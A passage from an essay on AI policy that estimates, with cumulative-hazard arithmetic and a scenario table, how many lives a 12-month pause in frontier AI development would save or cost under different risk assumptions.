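A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matters most. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to 40%. To apply the same effect to a smaller risk, the model uses the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the danger in each month. For a probability p, it equals −ln(1 − p):

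75% risk: −ln(0.25) = 1.39

40% risk: −ln(0.60) = 0.51

The pause leaves 0.51 / 1.39, or about 37%, of the original hazard. A 5% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.051. Multiplying by 0.37 gives 0.019, or a risk of about 1.9%.

Now suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe always means the death of all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the 60 million deaths that occur each year, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. The pause then saves, on average:

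8 billion × (5% − 1.9%) − 6 million = 242 million lives

The same calculation with other assumptions gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Average effect of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's median, and the pause works as in the model | 5% | 1.9% | Saves 242 million lives |
| The superforecasters' median, and the pause works as in the model | 0.38% | 0.14% | Saves 13 million lives |
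| ESPAI's median, and developers learn almost nothing | 5% | 4.95% | Costs 2 million lives |
| ESPAI's median, and a careless rival takes the lead | 5% | 6% | Costs 86 million lives |

With the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, which is 13 times lower than the researchers', a pause is still worthwhile in the model, but the benefit is much smaller. The result depends mainly on the assumption that a pause would remove most of the danger, which the model doesn't derive from evidence. With a 5% risk, a pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile, but the result would reverse if a pause raised the risk.

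If the expected benefits of AI are large enough, they can also determine whether a pause is worthwhile. If AI were about to prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a 12-month pause would still be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, because eliminating a 0.38% risk entirely would save only about 30 million lives on average. Counting future generations would make extinction a much greater loss, which strengthens the argument for a pause that reduces the risk and against one that increases it.

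Survey designers could therefore learn more about researchers' policy views by asking how much a one-year pause would change the risk, first if every frontier developer took part and then if only American companies did. A researcher who expects a pause by all developers to reduce the risk and an American-only pause to increase it could oppose stopping now and still sign *Pacing the Frontier*, because a reliable way to check on rivals would make a pause by all developers possible.
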